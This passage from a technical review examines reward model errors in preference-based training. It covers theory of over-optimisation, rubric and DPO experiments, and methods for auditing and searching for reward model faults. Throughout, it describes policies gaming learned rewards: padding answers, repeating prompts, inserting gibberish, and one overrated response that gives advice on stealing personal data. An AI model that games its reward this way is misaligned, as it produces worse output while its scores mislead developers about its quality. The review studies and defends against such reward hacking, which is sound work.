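- The learned rewards have the same distribution as the true ones, so f only shuffles the scores.

Under these assumptions, the KL divergence depends on β but not on f, and the trained policy's mean true reward is

∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) · exp(u/β) du / (β(exp(1/β) − 1))

Here u is a learned score, and f⁻¹(u) is the true reward of the outputs that receive it. The formula averages true rewards with weights that grow exponentially with the learned score. When β is 0.1, the top tenth of learned scores gets 63% of the weight and the bottom half gets 0.7%.

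Zhang and colleagues compare four patterns: a correct reward model, one that reverses the whole ranking, one that reverses only the best outputs, and one that reverses only the worst. For a few sizes of error, the formula gives these mean true rewards:

| Reward model | β = 0.1 (KL 1.3) | β = 0.02 (KL 2.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Everything reversed | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Top 10% reversed | 0.89 | 0.92 |
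| Top 50% reversed | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Bottom 90% reversed | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| Bottom 60% reversed | 0.89 | 0.98 |

They conclude that over-optimisation comes mainly from errors at the high end, and that ranking the best outputs correctly is sufficient. If the reward model gets only the top 10% right, the policy approaches the optimum once it has moved a moderate distance from the starting policy. If it gets the top 40% right, the policy is nearly optimal even at smaller distances. This is striking because completely reversing the scores of the remaining outputs is the most damaging way to shuffle them among themselves.

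At β = 0.1, however, reversing the bottom 90% does far more damage than reversing the top 10%, because the policy still produces many outputs from outside the top tenth. When only the top 10% is reversed, stronger optimisation pushes the mean towards 0.90 instead of 1. The policy misses some improvement, but the loss is small because every output in the top tenth is good. True quality falls sharply only if the reward model gives top scores to outputs that are well below the top.

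### The rubric experiments

To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues used rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria written for each prompt. A language model checks a response against the criteria, and the reward is the weighted share that the response meets. GPT-4.1 wrote the first version of each rubric from the prompt alone, then compared pairs of responses and revised the rubric to distinguish between the two. The "good" pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the "great" pairs from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the "diverse" pairs from 16 leading models.

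The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base on each set of rubrics, and GPT-4.1 compared each resulting policy's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. The last two columns show how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on pairs of strong and weak responses.

| Rubrics revised with | Win rate, general prompts | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance | Accuracy, strong pairs | Accuracy, weak pairs |
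|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No responses | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| 1 good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| 1 great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| 4 great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| 4 great and diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

Ties count as errors, so an accuracy below 50% isn't necessarily worse than guessing. One great pair raised accuracy on strong responses by 5.5 points and on weak ones by only 0.5, and the policies improved, much as the theorem predicts. The last row fits the theorem less well, because diversity raised all three win rates even though accuracy fell slightly on strong pairs and rose slightly on weak ones. With 1,000 prompts, accuracy differences that small could easily be chance.

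In longer runs on health and finance, policies trained on the initial rubrics or on rubrics revised with a single pair peaked early and then got worse. With four great and diverse pairs, the decline came much later. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the answers, which could inflate the win rates. But scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria based on expert judgement, also rose, from 0.300 with the initial rubrics to 0.351 with the best ones.

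In these experiments, comparisons between great responses refined a reward that already penalised basic mistakes. In one medical example, the initial rubric gave high weight to the correct diagnosis and to recognising an emergency. Two great responses tied at 18 points out of 20, and the revised rubric separated them by requiring urgent imaging. A wrong diagnosis would have lost points under both rubrics.

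The same paper has a test closer to the problem with frontier queries. Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models on pairs of answers to health questions, again with labels from GPT-4.1:

| Responses in the training pairs | Policy's win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| The starting policy's own | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Both | 30.7% | 0.303 |

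Training only on great responses made the policy worse. The cause is unclear because those responses also came from a different model and may have been closer in quality, which would make the labels noisier. Using both kinds of responses doubled the data and raised the win rate but not the HealthBench score. The researchers suspect that the reward model had learned superficial features that appeal to the judge.

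### A worthless output with an excellent score

The exponential weight in the theorem is largest for outputs with a high *learned* reward, whatever their true quality. When only the bottom c% is in the wrong order, the worst output can score no higher than the boundary of that group, so it never outranks an output in the correctly ordered top. Ranking the top correctly is therefore sufficient only if no other output gets a top score, which comparisons among good outputs cannot test.

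The assumption that the learned reward depends only on true reward is also restrictive. It implies that two equally bad answers must get the same score, which rules out a reward model that overrates one of them for being very long or confidently worded.

A small example shows what can happen without these restrictions. Suppose the true rewards of the starting policy's outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model scores all of them correctly except for one in 1,000, which have a true reward of 0 but get a learned score of M. With β at 0.1, these misscored outputs have a total weight of 0.001 × exp(10M) in the trained policy, against about 2,200 for all the others.

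| Score M of the worthless outputs | Their weight | Their share of the trained policy's outputs | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 1% | 0.89 |
| 1.25 | 268 | 11% | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 3,269 | 60% | 0.36 |
| 2 | 485,165 | 99.5% | 0.00 |

Pairwise accuracy is about 99.8% in every row, as in the earlier example of 1,000 ranked outputs. Without the error, the mean true reward would be 0.90. At M = 1.5, the policy's mean learned reward rises to 1.26, so training would look very successful.

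The theorem's assumption about the distribution of scores rules out any M above 1, which excludes all the serious damage in the table. The rubric scores were also capped, since a response can't meet more than 100% of the criteria, but an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model has no cap on its scores.

Rarity helps less than one might hope. If the starting policy produces the worthless outputs with probability q, they take over half of the trained policy's outputs at roughly

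M = 1 + β·ln(β/q)

That is 1.46 for one output in 1,000 and 2.15 for one in a million. An output a thousand times rarer needs a score only 0.69 higher to have the same effect. A stronger KL penalty only partly fixes the problem. If the developer raised β until the KL divergence returned to 1.3, the level it would have without the error, worthless outputs with M = 1.5 would still make up about 14% of outputs, and the mean true reward would be 0.73.

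Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, so it makes no difference how far M exceeds 1. The highest-scoring of 16 responses would be worthless 1.6% of the time, compared with 63% for the highest-scoring of 1,000. The same reward model can therefore work well when N is small and fail when N is large.

Experiments in *RewardBench 2* (2025) are consistent with this. Across 113 reward models, scores on its benchmark correlated at 0.87 with results from best-of-16 sampling, but they were a much weaker predictor of results from reinforcement learning. In tests with 17 reward models, policies trained on reward models scoring anywhere from 50 to 69 performed about equally well. However, performance dropped sharply when the reward model started from a different language model than the policy or had trained on different prompts. The experiments did not trace the drop to particular overrated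 responses, so other explanations are possible.

### How extreme are the errors?

The damage in the example depends on how quickly large errors become rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes the general case. If the error distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential, some policies can achieve an arbitrarily high learned reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy, with no gain in true utility. A KL penalty cannot rule out these policies, because they produce hugely overrated outputs too rarely to incur a large penalty. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, and utility has no upper limit, loosening the penalty raises true utility without limit.

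Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text that one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, scores too highly. The best text they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the learned reward by less than 0.03.

This is good evidence that a KL penalty protects against strings of near-nonsense. It is weaker evidence that the penalty protects against fluent but wrong answers, which a language model might produce fairly often. Kwa and colleagues also think that real errors are probably not independent of quality. Their largest sample of ordinary responses, 16,000, would probably not contain a one-in-a-million output.

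*CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) builds on the argument in *Chasing the Tail*. It points out that the high-reward region moves as the policy changes, so rubrics fixed before training cannot stay accurate there. At each training step, the method compares the policy's highest-scoring response with a reference answer from GPT-4.1. If the response has exploited a loophole, a judge model rewrites the criterion or adds a new one. Any response that violates an added criterion gets zero reward. If there was no exploit, the judge looks for a real difference in quality and turns it into a sharper criterion.

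Li and colleagues' method was the only one they compared whose win rate against the reference answers kept improving over 300 training steps. The method targets the responses that the learned reward model scores highest, so it can catch a bad response with an excellent score as soon as the policy produces one. The result therefore supports checking whatever scores highest more than it supports collecting comparisons only between good responses.

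### Overrated and underrated options under thin data

The one-in-1,000 example assumed the error. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2025) shows how such errors can arise by chance when judges rarely compare an option. In the paper's terms, Type I reward hacking results when poor options look better than they are, and Type II when good options look worse.

One of their examples has three options. A and B are both worth 1, and C is worth 0. The starting policy chooses C about 16% of the time, which is the best that this simple class of policies can do. Almost all of the N comparisons are between A and B, and on average just one is between A and C.

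The chance of exactly one comparison between A and C is at least 37%, and under the Bradley–Terry model C wins it 27% of the time. So with probability at least 10%, the only evidence about C is a win over A. Collecting more data in the same proportions does not remove this risk, because C still gets only about one comparison.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then raises C's probability as far as the policy class allows. Even if the policy already has the right settings for A and B, it ends up producing C a third of the time, and its mean reward falls from 0.84 to 0.67. The KL penalty does not help, because no other comparison lowers C's probability. Changing β rescales the loss but does not move its minimum. The new policy's KL divergence from the old one is only about 0.1, so a developer monitoring it would see nothing unusual.

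The opposite error, underrating a good option, can make a policy worse at something it already does well. Rashidinejad and Tian construct a case where the starting policy is again the best in its class, but the data contains few comparisons of a good option. If that option loses by bad luck, training lowers the policy's mean reward by more than 0.1. This also has at least a 10% chance of happening.

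Datasets collected near the frontier could plausibly have both problems, since they may include a few stray comparisons of bad outputs and too few comparisons of some unusual but good ones. Enough comparisons of the neglected options would remove the resulting errors, but not those caused by misspecification.

Rashidinejad and Tian propose a separate remedy for each error. The first, POWER, searches for a policy that does well even under an unfavourable reward function that still fits the comparisons. In practice, it adds a term that makes the preferred responses in the data more likely and adjusts for response length. They prove that the resulting policy falls short of the best policy that the data covers well by at most an amount proportional to 1/√N. In the example with A, B and C, POWER finds the best policy once N is large enough or the added term is strong enough.

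POWER does not prevent the second error, so they add dynamic labels. During training, each label gradually moves towards the value at which it would no longer change the policy. For a pair that rarely appears in the data, the label reaches that value before the policy has moved much, so the policy keeps its original preference. For a common pair, the policy learns the preference in the data.

The table compares the methods on 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models. It shows length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following. SimPO is an existing method that normalises for length, as POWER does, but lacks POWER's extra term.

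| Training data | Before training | DPO | SimPO | POWER | POWER with dynamic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, existing responses | 8.0% | 18.5% | 25.4% | 29.6% | 31.5% |
| HelpSteer2, the model's own responses | 33.4% | 40.9% | 43.2% | 43.5% | 47.2% |
| UltraFeedback, existing responses | 4.8% | 22.5% | 24.4% | 23.7% | 27.0% |
| UltraFeedback, the model's own responses | 33.4% | 44.2% | 43.2% | 46.9% | 49.0% |

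Dynamic labels added two to four points in every setting. The evidence that POWER protects against overrated options is weaker. Most of POWER's largest gain over DPO could come from the length adjustment, since SimPO did nearly as well there. Rashidinejad and Tian expected larger gains with existing responses, which differ more from the model's own, but the gains were clearly larger only with HelpSteer2. None of these benchmarks measured how often the data misrepresented options that were rarely compared.

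### Which errors can a policy tolerate?

Rare outputs may be less dangerous in real training than at the exact optimum, because training has to find them first. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses the path that training takes under policy gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models. These methods make outputs more likely if they score above the policy's current average. The theory covers a simple class of policies with a single prompt and no KL penalty.

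Errors among low-scoring outputs are mostly harmless. An output that scores below the starting policy's average generally does not gain probability, so how far below hardly matters. A reward model trained only on strong responses can therefore give a terrible answer the same score as a poor one without much harm, as long as both score below that average.

Whether that condition holds depends on the policy. The retrained HalfCheetah policies may not have met it, because their initial behavior was far worse than the behavior in most of the queried clips. In the theorem of Zhang and colleagues, too, the top outputs are the best of what the *starting* policy produces.

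If a reward model overrates a bad output, the error is harmless only while the policy almost never produces that output. Shang and colleagues prove that errors on sufficiently improbable outputs have a negligible effect up to any given training time. But the probability threshold for this shrinks exponentially as that time increases, so longer training gives less protection. If the policy does start producing a bad output that scores above the best ones, it can end up producing little else.

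A bad output can stall training even if its score is only somewhat above average. If the policy produces it more often than the best output, training can concentrate on it first and stay there for a very long time. For the same reason, some reward errors help. In one simulation, the best output was worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and the rest −1. With correct rewards, the policy got stuck on the mediocre output. When the researchers wrongly scored that output at −1, the policy went straight to the best one.

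If the reward model underrates a good output that the policy rarely produced before training, the policy misses a possible improvement. If the output was already common, training can make the policy worse than it was at the start, as in the second kind of error that Rashidinejad and Tian describe.

Shang and colleagues turned part of this analysis into a measure that ignores a wrongly ordered pair if the worse response scores below the policy's average. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The new measure usually predicted the improvement in a simulated true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. So knowing which errors are harmful in principle does not yet let us reliably tell from a test set which reward model will train the best policy.

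## How can errors outside the queried region be detected?

The surest way to detect these errors is to have judges label outputs from outside the queried region, though a random sample seldom includes rare faults. Developers can find more of these faults by training a policy on the reward and checking its outputs, or by searching directly for outputs that the reward model misjudges. Some warning signs need no new labels and help developers decide where to look, but they can't show that a reward model is sound.

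### Why one accuracy figure misleads

Developers usually test a reward model on a benchmark of responses by various models, but the results can lead them to the opposite of the correct conclusion. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models for one policy, Pythia-2.8B, using a stronger reward model in place of human judges. They varied the share of prompts whose training pairs came from the policy itself. The other pairs came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses by other models.

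| Share of prompts with the policy's own responses | Accuracy on the policy's own outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |

A developer who had only the right-hand column would pick the last reward model, which is the worst at ordering the outputs it will score. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on UltraFeedback but low accuracy on the policy's own outputs worked poorly for training the policy and tended to cause over-optimisation. Attenuation may explain why most figures in the middle column are lower, since one policy's outputs are often similar, but it does not explain why the reward models' ranking nearly reverses.

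Reward models with higher benchmark scores have also produced worse chatbots in training. For *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), Frick, Li and colleagues used each of nine reward models to train a separate copy of the chatbot Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each reward model scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and its copy of the chatbot learned from the resulting pairs by direct preference optimisation. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots, cast 12,190 votes on the results. Those of these reward models that scored higher on RewardBench, the main benchmark at the time, tended to produce worse chatbots. Four of the nine trained chatbots scored slightly below the untrained one, although the differences were within the margin of error.

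Range restriction may explain part of this. Frick and colleagues chose reward models that scored well on RewardBench and were also popular and new. Selecting on a mixture of qualities can make unrelated qualities look negatively correlated, as it did in the simulation by Sackett and colleagues. The result is therefore weak evidence that RewardBench was uninformative about reward models in general. But a developer choosing among the leading reward models faced much the same selected group, and the benchmark did not help with that choice.

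*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models that write out their reasons before choosing a response. The two models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, scored within a point of each other on three benchmarks. Each was then used to train the same starting policy, and the learned reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed on general, science, coding and instruction-following tests.

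### A labelled audit sample

A developer can look for errors outside the queried region by drawing an audit sample of outputs without regard to the reward model's scores. Judges compare the outputs, and the developer checks whether the reward model agrees with them. The sample needs to deliberately include outputs from weak and strong models, early and late versions of the policy, and human writers, in different languages, lengths and formats. The developer then reports accuracy separately for each group, or stratum.

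An average over strata can hide a serious weakness in one of them. Frick and colleagues also tested whether reward models preferred correct answers to incorrect ones. InternLM2-7B-Reward averaged an unremarkable 60% over five subjects, but it preferred the correct answer in 73% of mathematics pairs and only 44% of coding pairs, which is worse than guessing.

A reward model's weakest strata may matter most. When Frick and colleagues tried to predict which reward models would produce the best chatbots, nearly every measure predicted this better when they used the low end of a reward model's category scores instead of the average. For accuracy, the correlation with chatbot performance peaked at 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit weakness in any one domain. That is plausible, but the correlation comes from nine reward models, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.96, and they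 chose it after trying several cut-offs.

Judges need to label about 200 pairs per stratum for a useful estimate. At an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 0.032

or about 3 percentage points, so the true figure probably lies between 64% and 76%. The difference between two such strata has a standard error of about 4.6 points, which means that a gap of less than 9 points could easily be chance. Ten strata would need 2,000 labels, a small addition to the roughly 118,000 helpfulness comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected.

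Some of the pairs should contain replies from different strata. Suppose a reward model is 100% accurate within English and within Hindi, but adds three points to every English reply. It will score many bad English replies above good Hindi ones, and only comparisons between the languages will reveal the error. With six strata there are 21 combinations to check, including each stratum with itself. That requires 4,200 labels at 200 per combination, so a developer might collect fewer for the less worrying combinations.

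Low agreement between the reward model and judges can mean that the model is wrong or just that the responses are close in quality, since strong responses are hard to tell apart. The model's predicted probabilities help distinguish these cases. If it gives the likelier winner an average probability of 62% in a stratum and judges agree with it 61% of the time, the pairs are probably just close. If the average probability is 85% and judges still agree only 61% of the time, the model is making confident errors in that stratum.

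Labels can also be least reliable among strong responses, particularly when another language model supplies them. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic rankings of chatbots with rankings based on human votes. For length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0, a popular evaluator, the rank correlation was 0.87 over all the chatbots but 0.20 among pairs whose scores differed by less than two points. Restricting the comparison to chatbots with similar scores would lower the correlation somewhat even with an excellent judge. Still, an audit that relies on a language model's labels needs to compare them with human labels in every stratum, not just overall.

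The audit's main weakness is rare faults:

| Share of outputs with the fault | Chance that 200 random outputs include one | Outputs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | almost 100% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 87% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 18% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.02% | about 3 million |

Even a sample that includes the fault might not reveal it, since one wrong pair among 200 changes accuracy by only half a percentage point, so someone has to read the pairs where the reward model disagrees with the label. The most urgent are those with bad outputs that the reward model scores above the policy's current average, because errors below that average are mostly harmless in the analysis by Shang and colleagues.

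### Auditing an optimised policy

Training a policy on the reward makes some rare faults common, so fewer samples are needed to find them. In the earlier example, the starting policy produces a worthless output once in 1,000 tries. When the reward model gives these outputs a score of 1.5, they make up 60% of the trained policy's outputs, and four samples have a 97% chance of including at least one. With a score of 1.25, the share is 11%, and about 26 samples give a 95% chance. Sampling the starting policy would take about 3,000 samples to reach a 95% chance in either case.

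Errors outside the queried region have to be judged by something independent of the reward model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, notes that exploitation raises the reward, so it cannot be detected from the reward. The guide recommends keeping full records of what the policy does. In one of its examples, an agent searched a great deal but did not ground its answers in what it found, which a developer can easily see in the records but not in a single score. Developers can also reread old records when they suspect a new problem.

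A developer can do this audit more cheaply with best-of-n sampling, which requires no training. In the same example, 3,000 generated responses have a 95% chance of including at least one worthless one. If worthless responses get the highest scores, the developer can divide the 3,000 into three groups of 1,000 and label only the highest-scoring response in each. This gives the same 95% chance of finding a worthless response with three labels instead of 3,000. Labelling some of the lowest-scoring responses too would catch good outputs that the reward model badly underrates.

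Detecting these errors requires no human labels on tasks with checkable answers. Frick and colleagues generated 32 responses to each prompt from benchmarks of such tasks, then had each reward model choose the best from a growing number of them. On a set of programming problems, many reward models chose worse responses as the number of candidates grew. This over-optimisation could be detected before training a policy. But sampling can only reach outputs that the starting policy produces fairly often. Finding a fault that occurs once in a million responses would require generating millions of them.

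The retraining test can also expose errors on outputs that the initial policy would almost never produce, because training can move the policy toward them. The new policy should be trained from scratch, for the reasons McKinney and colleagues showed, and with several random seeds, because results can vary as widely as they did in their two-room grid. If one run in five finds a particular fault, five runs have a 67% chance of exposing it, and 14 are needed for 95%. The runs should last at least as long as any training the developer plans, because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that a reward can pass a short retraining test and fail a longer one.

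Checking policies from several points in training, rather than only the last one, can show when exploitation began, so a developer can go back to an earlier version. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an AI agent that audited training runs to find this point. In three successful cases, the agent looked broadly across the run, identified a suspicious behavior, found versions of the policy from before and after it appeared, and narrowed the gap between them. In a fourth case, it looked only at the first and last versions. That is often enough to show that exploitation exists, since the final policy may use the shortcut constantly, but it doesn't show when the exploitation began.

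The successful cases mainly involved particular words, structures or templates, which leave visible traces. The researchers warn that detecting subtler exploitation may require stronger evaluators or human help. This limitation matters because a judge who can't recognise a fault will miss it, however often training produces it.

Changes in simple properties of the outputs, such as length, can also suggest reward model errors. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise its score by writing longer responses. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, length stayed much more stable and the policy did better when the evaluation controlled for style. Length takes almost no effort to monitor, though longer answers are sometimes better.

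An optimised policy reveals only the reward model faults that its own training happened to find. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary over-optimisation was also a poor way to detect faults. They trained policies on three leading reward models for three times the duration that gave the best results. Human judges agreed that the reward model had preferred the worse response in only 18–24% of the pairs tested. Many of the policies' responses were still good, apart from quirks such as excessive formatting.

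### Searching for faults

A developer who already suspects certain weaknesses can test for them by altering responses in ways that should not change which one is better. The original label still applies, so no judge has to look at the new pair. *Reward Auditor* (2025) ran such tests on many reward models, using ten kinds of alteration, and checked whether each drop in performance was statistically significant. Changes to response style lowered performance more, and more often, than controlled changes to the prompts.

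The weaknesses varied even within the InternLM2 family of reward models. The smallest of three models had significant problems with four of the ten alterations, the middle one with seven, and the largest with six. A developer therefore can't assume that a larger version has fewer faults or that related versions have the same ones. The tests also cover only the alterations their designers thought of.

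Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model itself to guide the search. Their method, REFORM, writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To find good responses that the reward model underrates, it works like this:

1. A policy that follows the desired preferences proposes the five likeliest next tokens.
2. The reward model scores the unfinished response with each of them added.
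3. The method picks a token that keeps the score low, with an extra term meant to keep the text fluent.
4. It repeats these steps until the response is complete, then keeps the response only if it scores below the one that judges had rejected.

The method finds overrated bad responses by starting instead from a policy trained on reversed preferences and picking tokens that raise the score. In one example, misspelt advice on stealing personal data scored 6.0, while the two correctly spelt answers in the original pair scored 3.4 and 2.8.

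Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM on two datasets about harmful requests. They compared it with simpler methods, which used random alterations or prompted a language model to vary particular attributes. REFORM was better at finding good responses that the reward model underrated. The simpler methods mostly failed at this but did about as well as REFORM at finding bad responses that the reward model overrated. REFORM found more overrated responses when the policy could propose ten or more tokens at each step, but the text became less readable.

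Some of the faults are debatable, because language models decided whether an altered response still belonged to its class mainly by judging how harmful it was. Several of the "good" responses are garbled refusals, which a reward model trained for general quality might reasonably score lower. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest that developers could have people label the results, which would settle such cases. They also acknowledge that the method doesn't explain the faults it finds and can't find them all.

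Bukharin and colleagues instead train a whole policy to attack the reward model. Its reward is

R₁ − λR₂

where R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack, R₂ is the score from a second reward model, and λ is usually greater than 1. This reward applies only if R₁ is above the average score of the starting policy's responses to the same prompt. The attacking policy therefore looks for responses that the target likes and the second reward model strongly dislikes. A filter then keeps those on which the two disagree unusually strongly.

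The researchers paired each attack with an ordinary response. The attack succeeded if the target scored it higher but human judges preferred the ordinary response. They tested 50 samples per method:

| Reward model under attack | Attacking policy | Ordinary over-optimisation | Swapping in synonyms | A fault that the attack found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 20% | 20% | Repeating the prompt |
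| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 24% | 13% | Gibberish in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 18% | 18% | Missing punctuation |

These reward models were among the best on RewardBench, so a high benchmark score does not rule out crude faults. The attacks transferred weakly, if at all, between reward models, which is another reason to audit each one separately.

The results also depended on who judged the attacks. For the 70-billion-parameter reward model, people confirmed 83% of the attacks, but the language model judge, Llama 405B, confirmed only 24%. An automated audit would have made that reward model look much safer than it was.

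A high attack success rate shows that the reward model has faults, but ordinary training may never reach them. The attacking policy was rewarded for finding disagreement between reward models, and a normal policy might never insert gibberish into a long answer. Repeating the prompt seems easier to discover by chance. Bukharin and colleagues point out that the method also misses bad responses that both reward models score highly. It does not look for good responses that are scored too low. One attack on an 8-billion-parameter reward model took about 192 GPU-hours, the same as ordinary policy training.

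### Signals that need no new labels

The most common warning sign is disagreement among reward models trained on different samples of the data or with different random seeds. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), which uses three such models, describes their disagreement as a proxy for detecting inputs unlike the training data. The idea is that the comparisons constrain the scores of unfamiliar outputs less, so those scores depend more on the sample and random seed.

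Bukharin and colleagues measured how well this works in a setting with a gold reward model. The correlation between disagreement and true quality was −0.05 for ordinary responses, which made disagreement almost useless for telling good from bad, and −0.70 for responses from the attacking policy. Strong disagreement can therefore be a useful warning sign. But the search had selected those responses because they caused disagreement, so the −0.70 probably overstates how well disagreement would detect faults that arise in normal training.

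Disagreement among reward models measures uncertainty from limited data, not errors that all the models share. In the answer-length example, more comparisons from the queried region would bring separately fitted straight lines closer together, so the models would disagree less about overlong answers while all still being wrong about them.

Distance from the training data is a more direct measure of unfamiliarity, but its usefulness depends on which features are compared. Comparing lengths would flag the overlong answer, while comparing topics would not. KL divergence from the starting policy can also stay low while quality falls, as in the three-option example by Rashidinejad and Tian. Distance can also raise false alarms, because reward models can remain fairly accurate on unfamiliar data. In the experiment by Pukdee and colleagues, reward models trained on safety data still ordered about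 three quarters of general-purpose pairs correctly.

*Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026) trains an auditor, a separate model that predicts when a reward model for robots will score behaviour too highly. The reward model scores imagined videos of what a robot might do. The researchers compared those scores with the results when robots carried out the same actions, then trained the auditor on the differences. Training requires real outcomes, but the auditor can then assess new videos without them. Because the auditor also learns from a limited set of cases, it may fail on unfamiliar behaviour just as the reward model does. Tien and colleagues had a similar problem when their policy seemed to exploit errors in the network meant to detect when the policy strayed.

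A reward model can also fail by giving a policy too little guidance. Razin and colleagues measure this with reward variance, the spread of learned scores over a policy's own outputs once all reward models are on the same scale. They prove that low variance makes policy gradient training slow, however accurate the scores are. In one experiment, they compressed the gaps between the true rewards without changing their order. This perfectly accurate reward improved the policy more slowly than several less accurate reward models did.

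Reward variance is easy to check, and a low value on a new policy's first attempts would point to the kind of failure that McKinney and colleagues suspected in HalfCheetah. But high variance doesn't guarantee a good reward model. Of four public reward models that Razin and colleagues tested, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gains in learned reward but not in true reward, because it was inaccurate. The best reward model also depended on the starting policy, so this check applies to a reward model and a particular policy together.

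Researchers can also try to work out what a reward model has learned. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained a reward model on an expert's behaviour in a small grid, where the agent earned a reward for reaching a goal square. They used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect the output, to guess the model's rule, then tested the guess on scenes they had edited by hand. The model gave a high score whenever no goal was visible. This worked in the original data because the agent covers the goal when it reaches it, but the model also gave a high score when the researchers removed the goal.

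Good behaviour alone would not expose this kind of error. Policies trained on the learned reward did almost as well as those trained on the true one, even in a new grid with two goals. Michaud and colleagues point out that the same reward would fail badly if the agent could reach an object that made the goals disappear. By interpreting the learned reward, they could tell that its rule was wrong, but not whether the error would ever make a policy perform worse.

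For language models, *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates possible explanations for a reward model's scores and tests them by altering responses. From only 50 scored pairs, it identified six suspected biases in RM-Mistral-7B, including higher scores for padding, prestigious-sounding language and numerical statements of uncertainty. Reward models trained to resist the suspected biases did better on two bias tests, which suggests that at least some of the biases were real. Fifty pairs can reveal biases that affect many scores, but they would rarely include a one-in-1,000 error.

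Reward models that write out their reasons allow another check. Lai and colleagues measured how often a correct choice came with a reason that did not match a reference explanation. For example, a reward model might prefer a comforting reply because it uses bullet points. The two reward models with nearly equal benchmark scores differed greatly:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-14B: correct choices with poor reasons | RRM-32B: correct choices with poor reasons |
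|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE Preference | 36.9% | 62.4% |

RRM-32B, whose policy collapsed, gave the worse reasons on all three. Poor reasons are a promising warning sign, but the two reward models differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't establish that poor reasons caused the collapse. The check also depends heavily on Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference explanations and judged whether the models' reasons matched them. Gemini 3 Pro's own reasons failed to match in less than 6% of its correct choices, the lowest rate of any model, but this may partly reflect its agreement with itself.

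## Which ways of collecting and using preference data reduce the errors?

Collecting new comparisons reduces these errors most reliably, if the comparisons cover outputs the policy is likely to produce and developers keep the old ones too. Methods that need no new labels can make better use of existing comparisons or keep the policy close to the outputs they cover, but these methods can't show how good an unfamiliar output is.

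### Asking about worse and stranger behaviour

The cheapest change is to stop throwing away poor behaviour. Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, do this for simulated robots that plan ahead with a dynamics model, a network that predicts the result of each action. The robot plans like this:

1. It samples many sequences of actions and predicts where each one leads.
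2. The reward model scores the predicted results.
3. The robot keeps the highest-scoring sequences and samples new ones near them.
4. It repeats this several times, so later batches score higher than earlier ones.

Liu and colleagues save top plans from the last batch and rejected plans from all the earlier ones. They then pick the pairs from this pool that should reveal the most about the reward. They argue that using only the last batch would force people to compare plans so similar that their answers would be unreliable. Collecting the rejected plans takes no extra work, and the robot doesn't have to carry any of them out.

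With 80 comparisons, a simulated arm that had to reach an itch earned an average true reward of −26.9, compared with −46.1 when trained with PEBBLE, an existing method with no dynamics model. But no experiment tested the broad pool separately from the planning, so the pool may have contributed little to the improvement. The simulated judge also never made mistakes and skipped close pairs, so similar plans could not have produced wrong labels.

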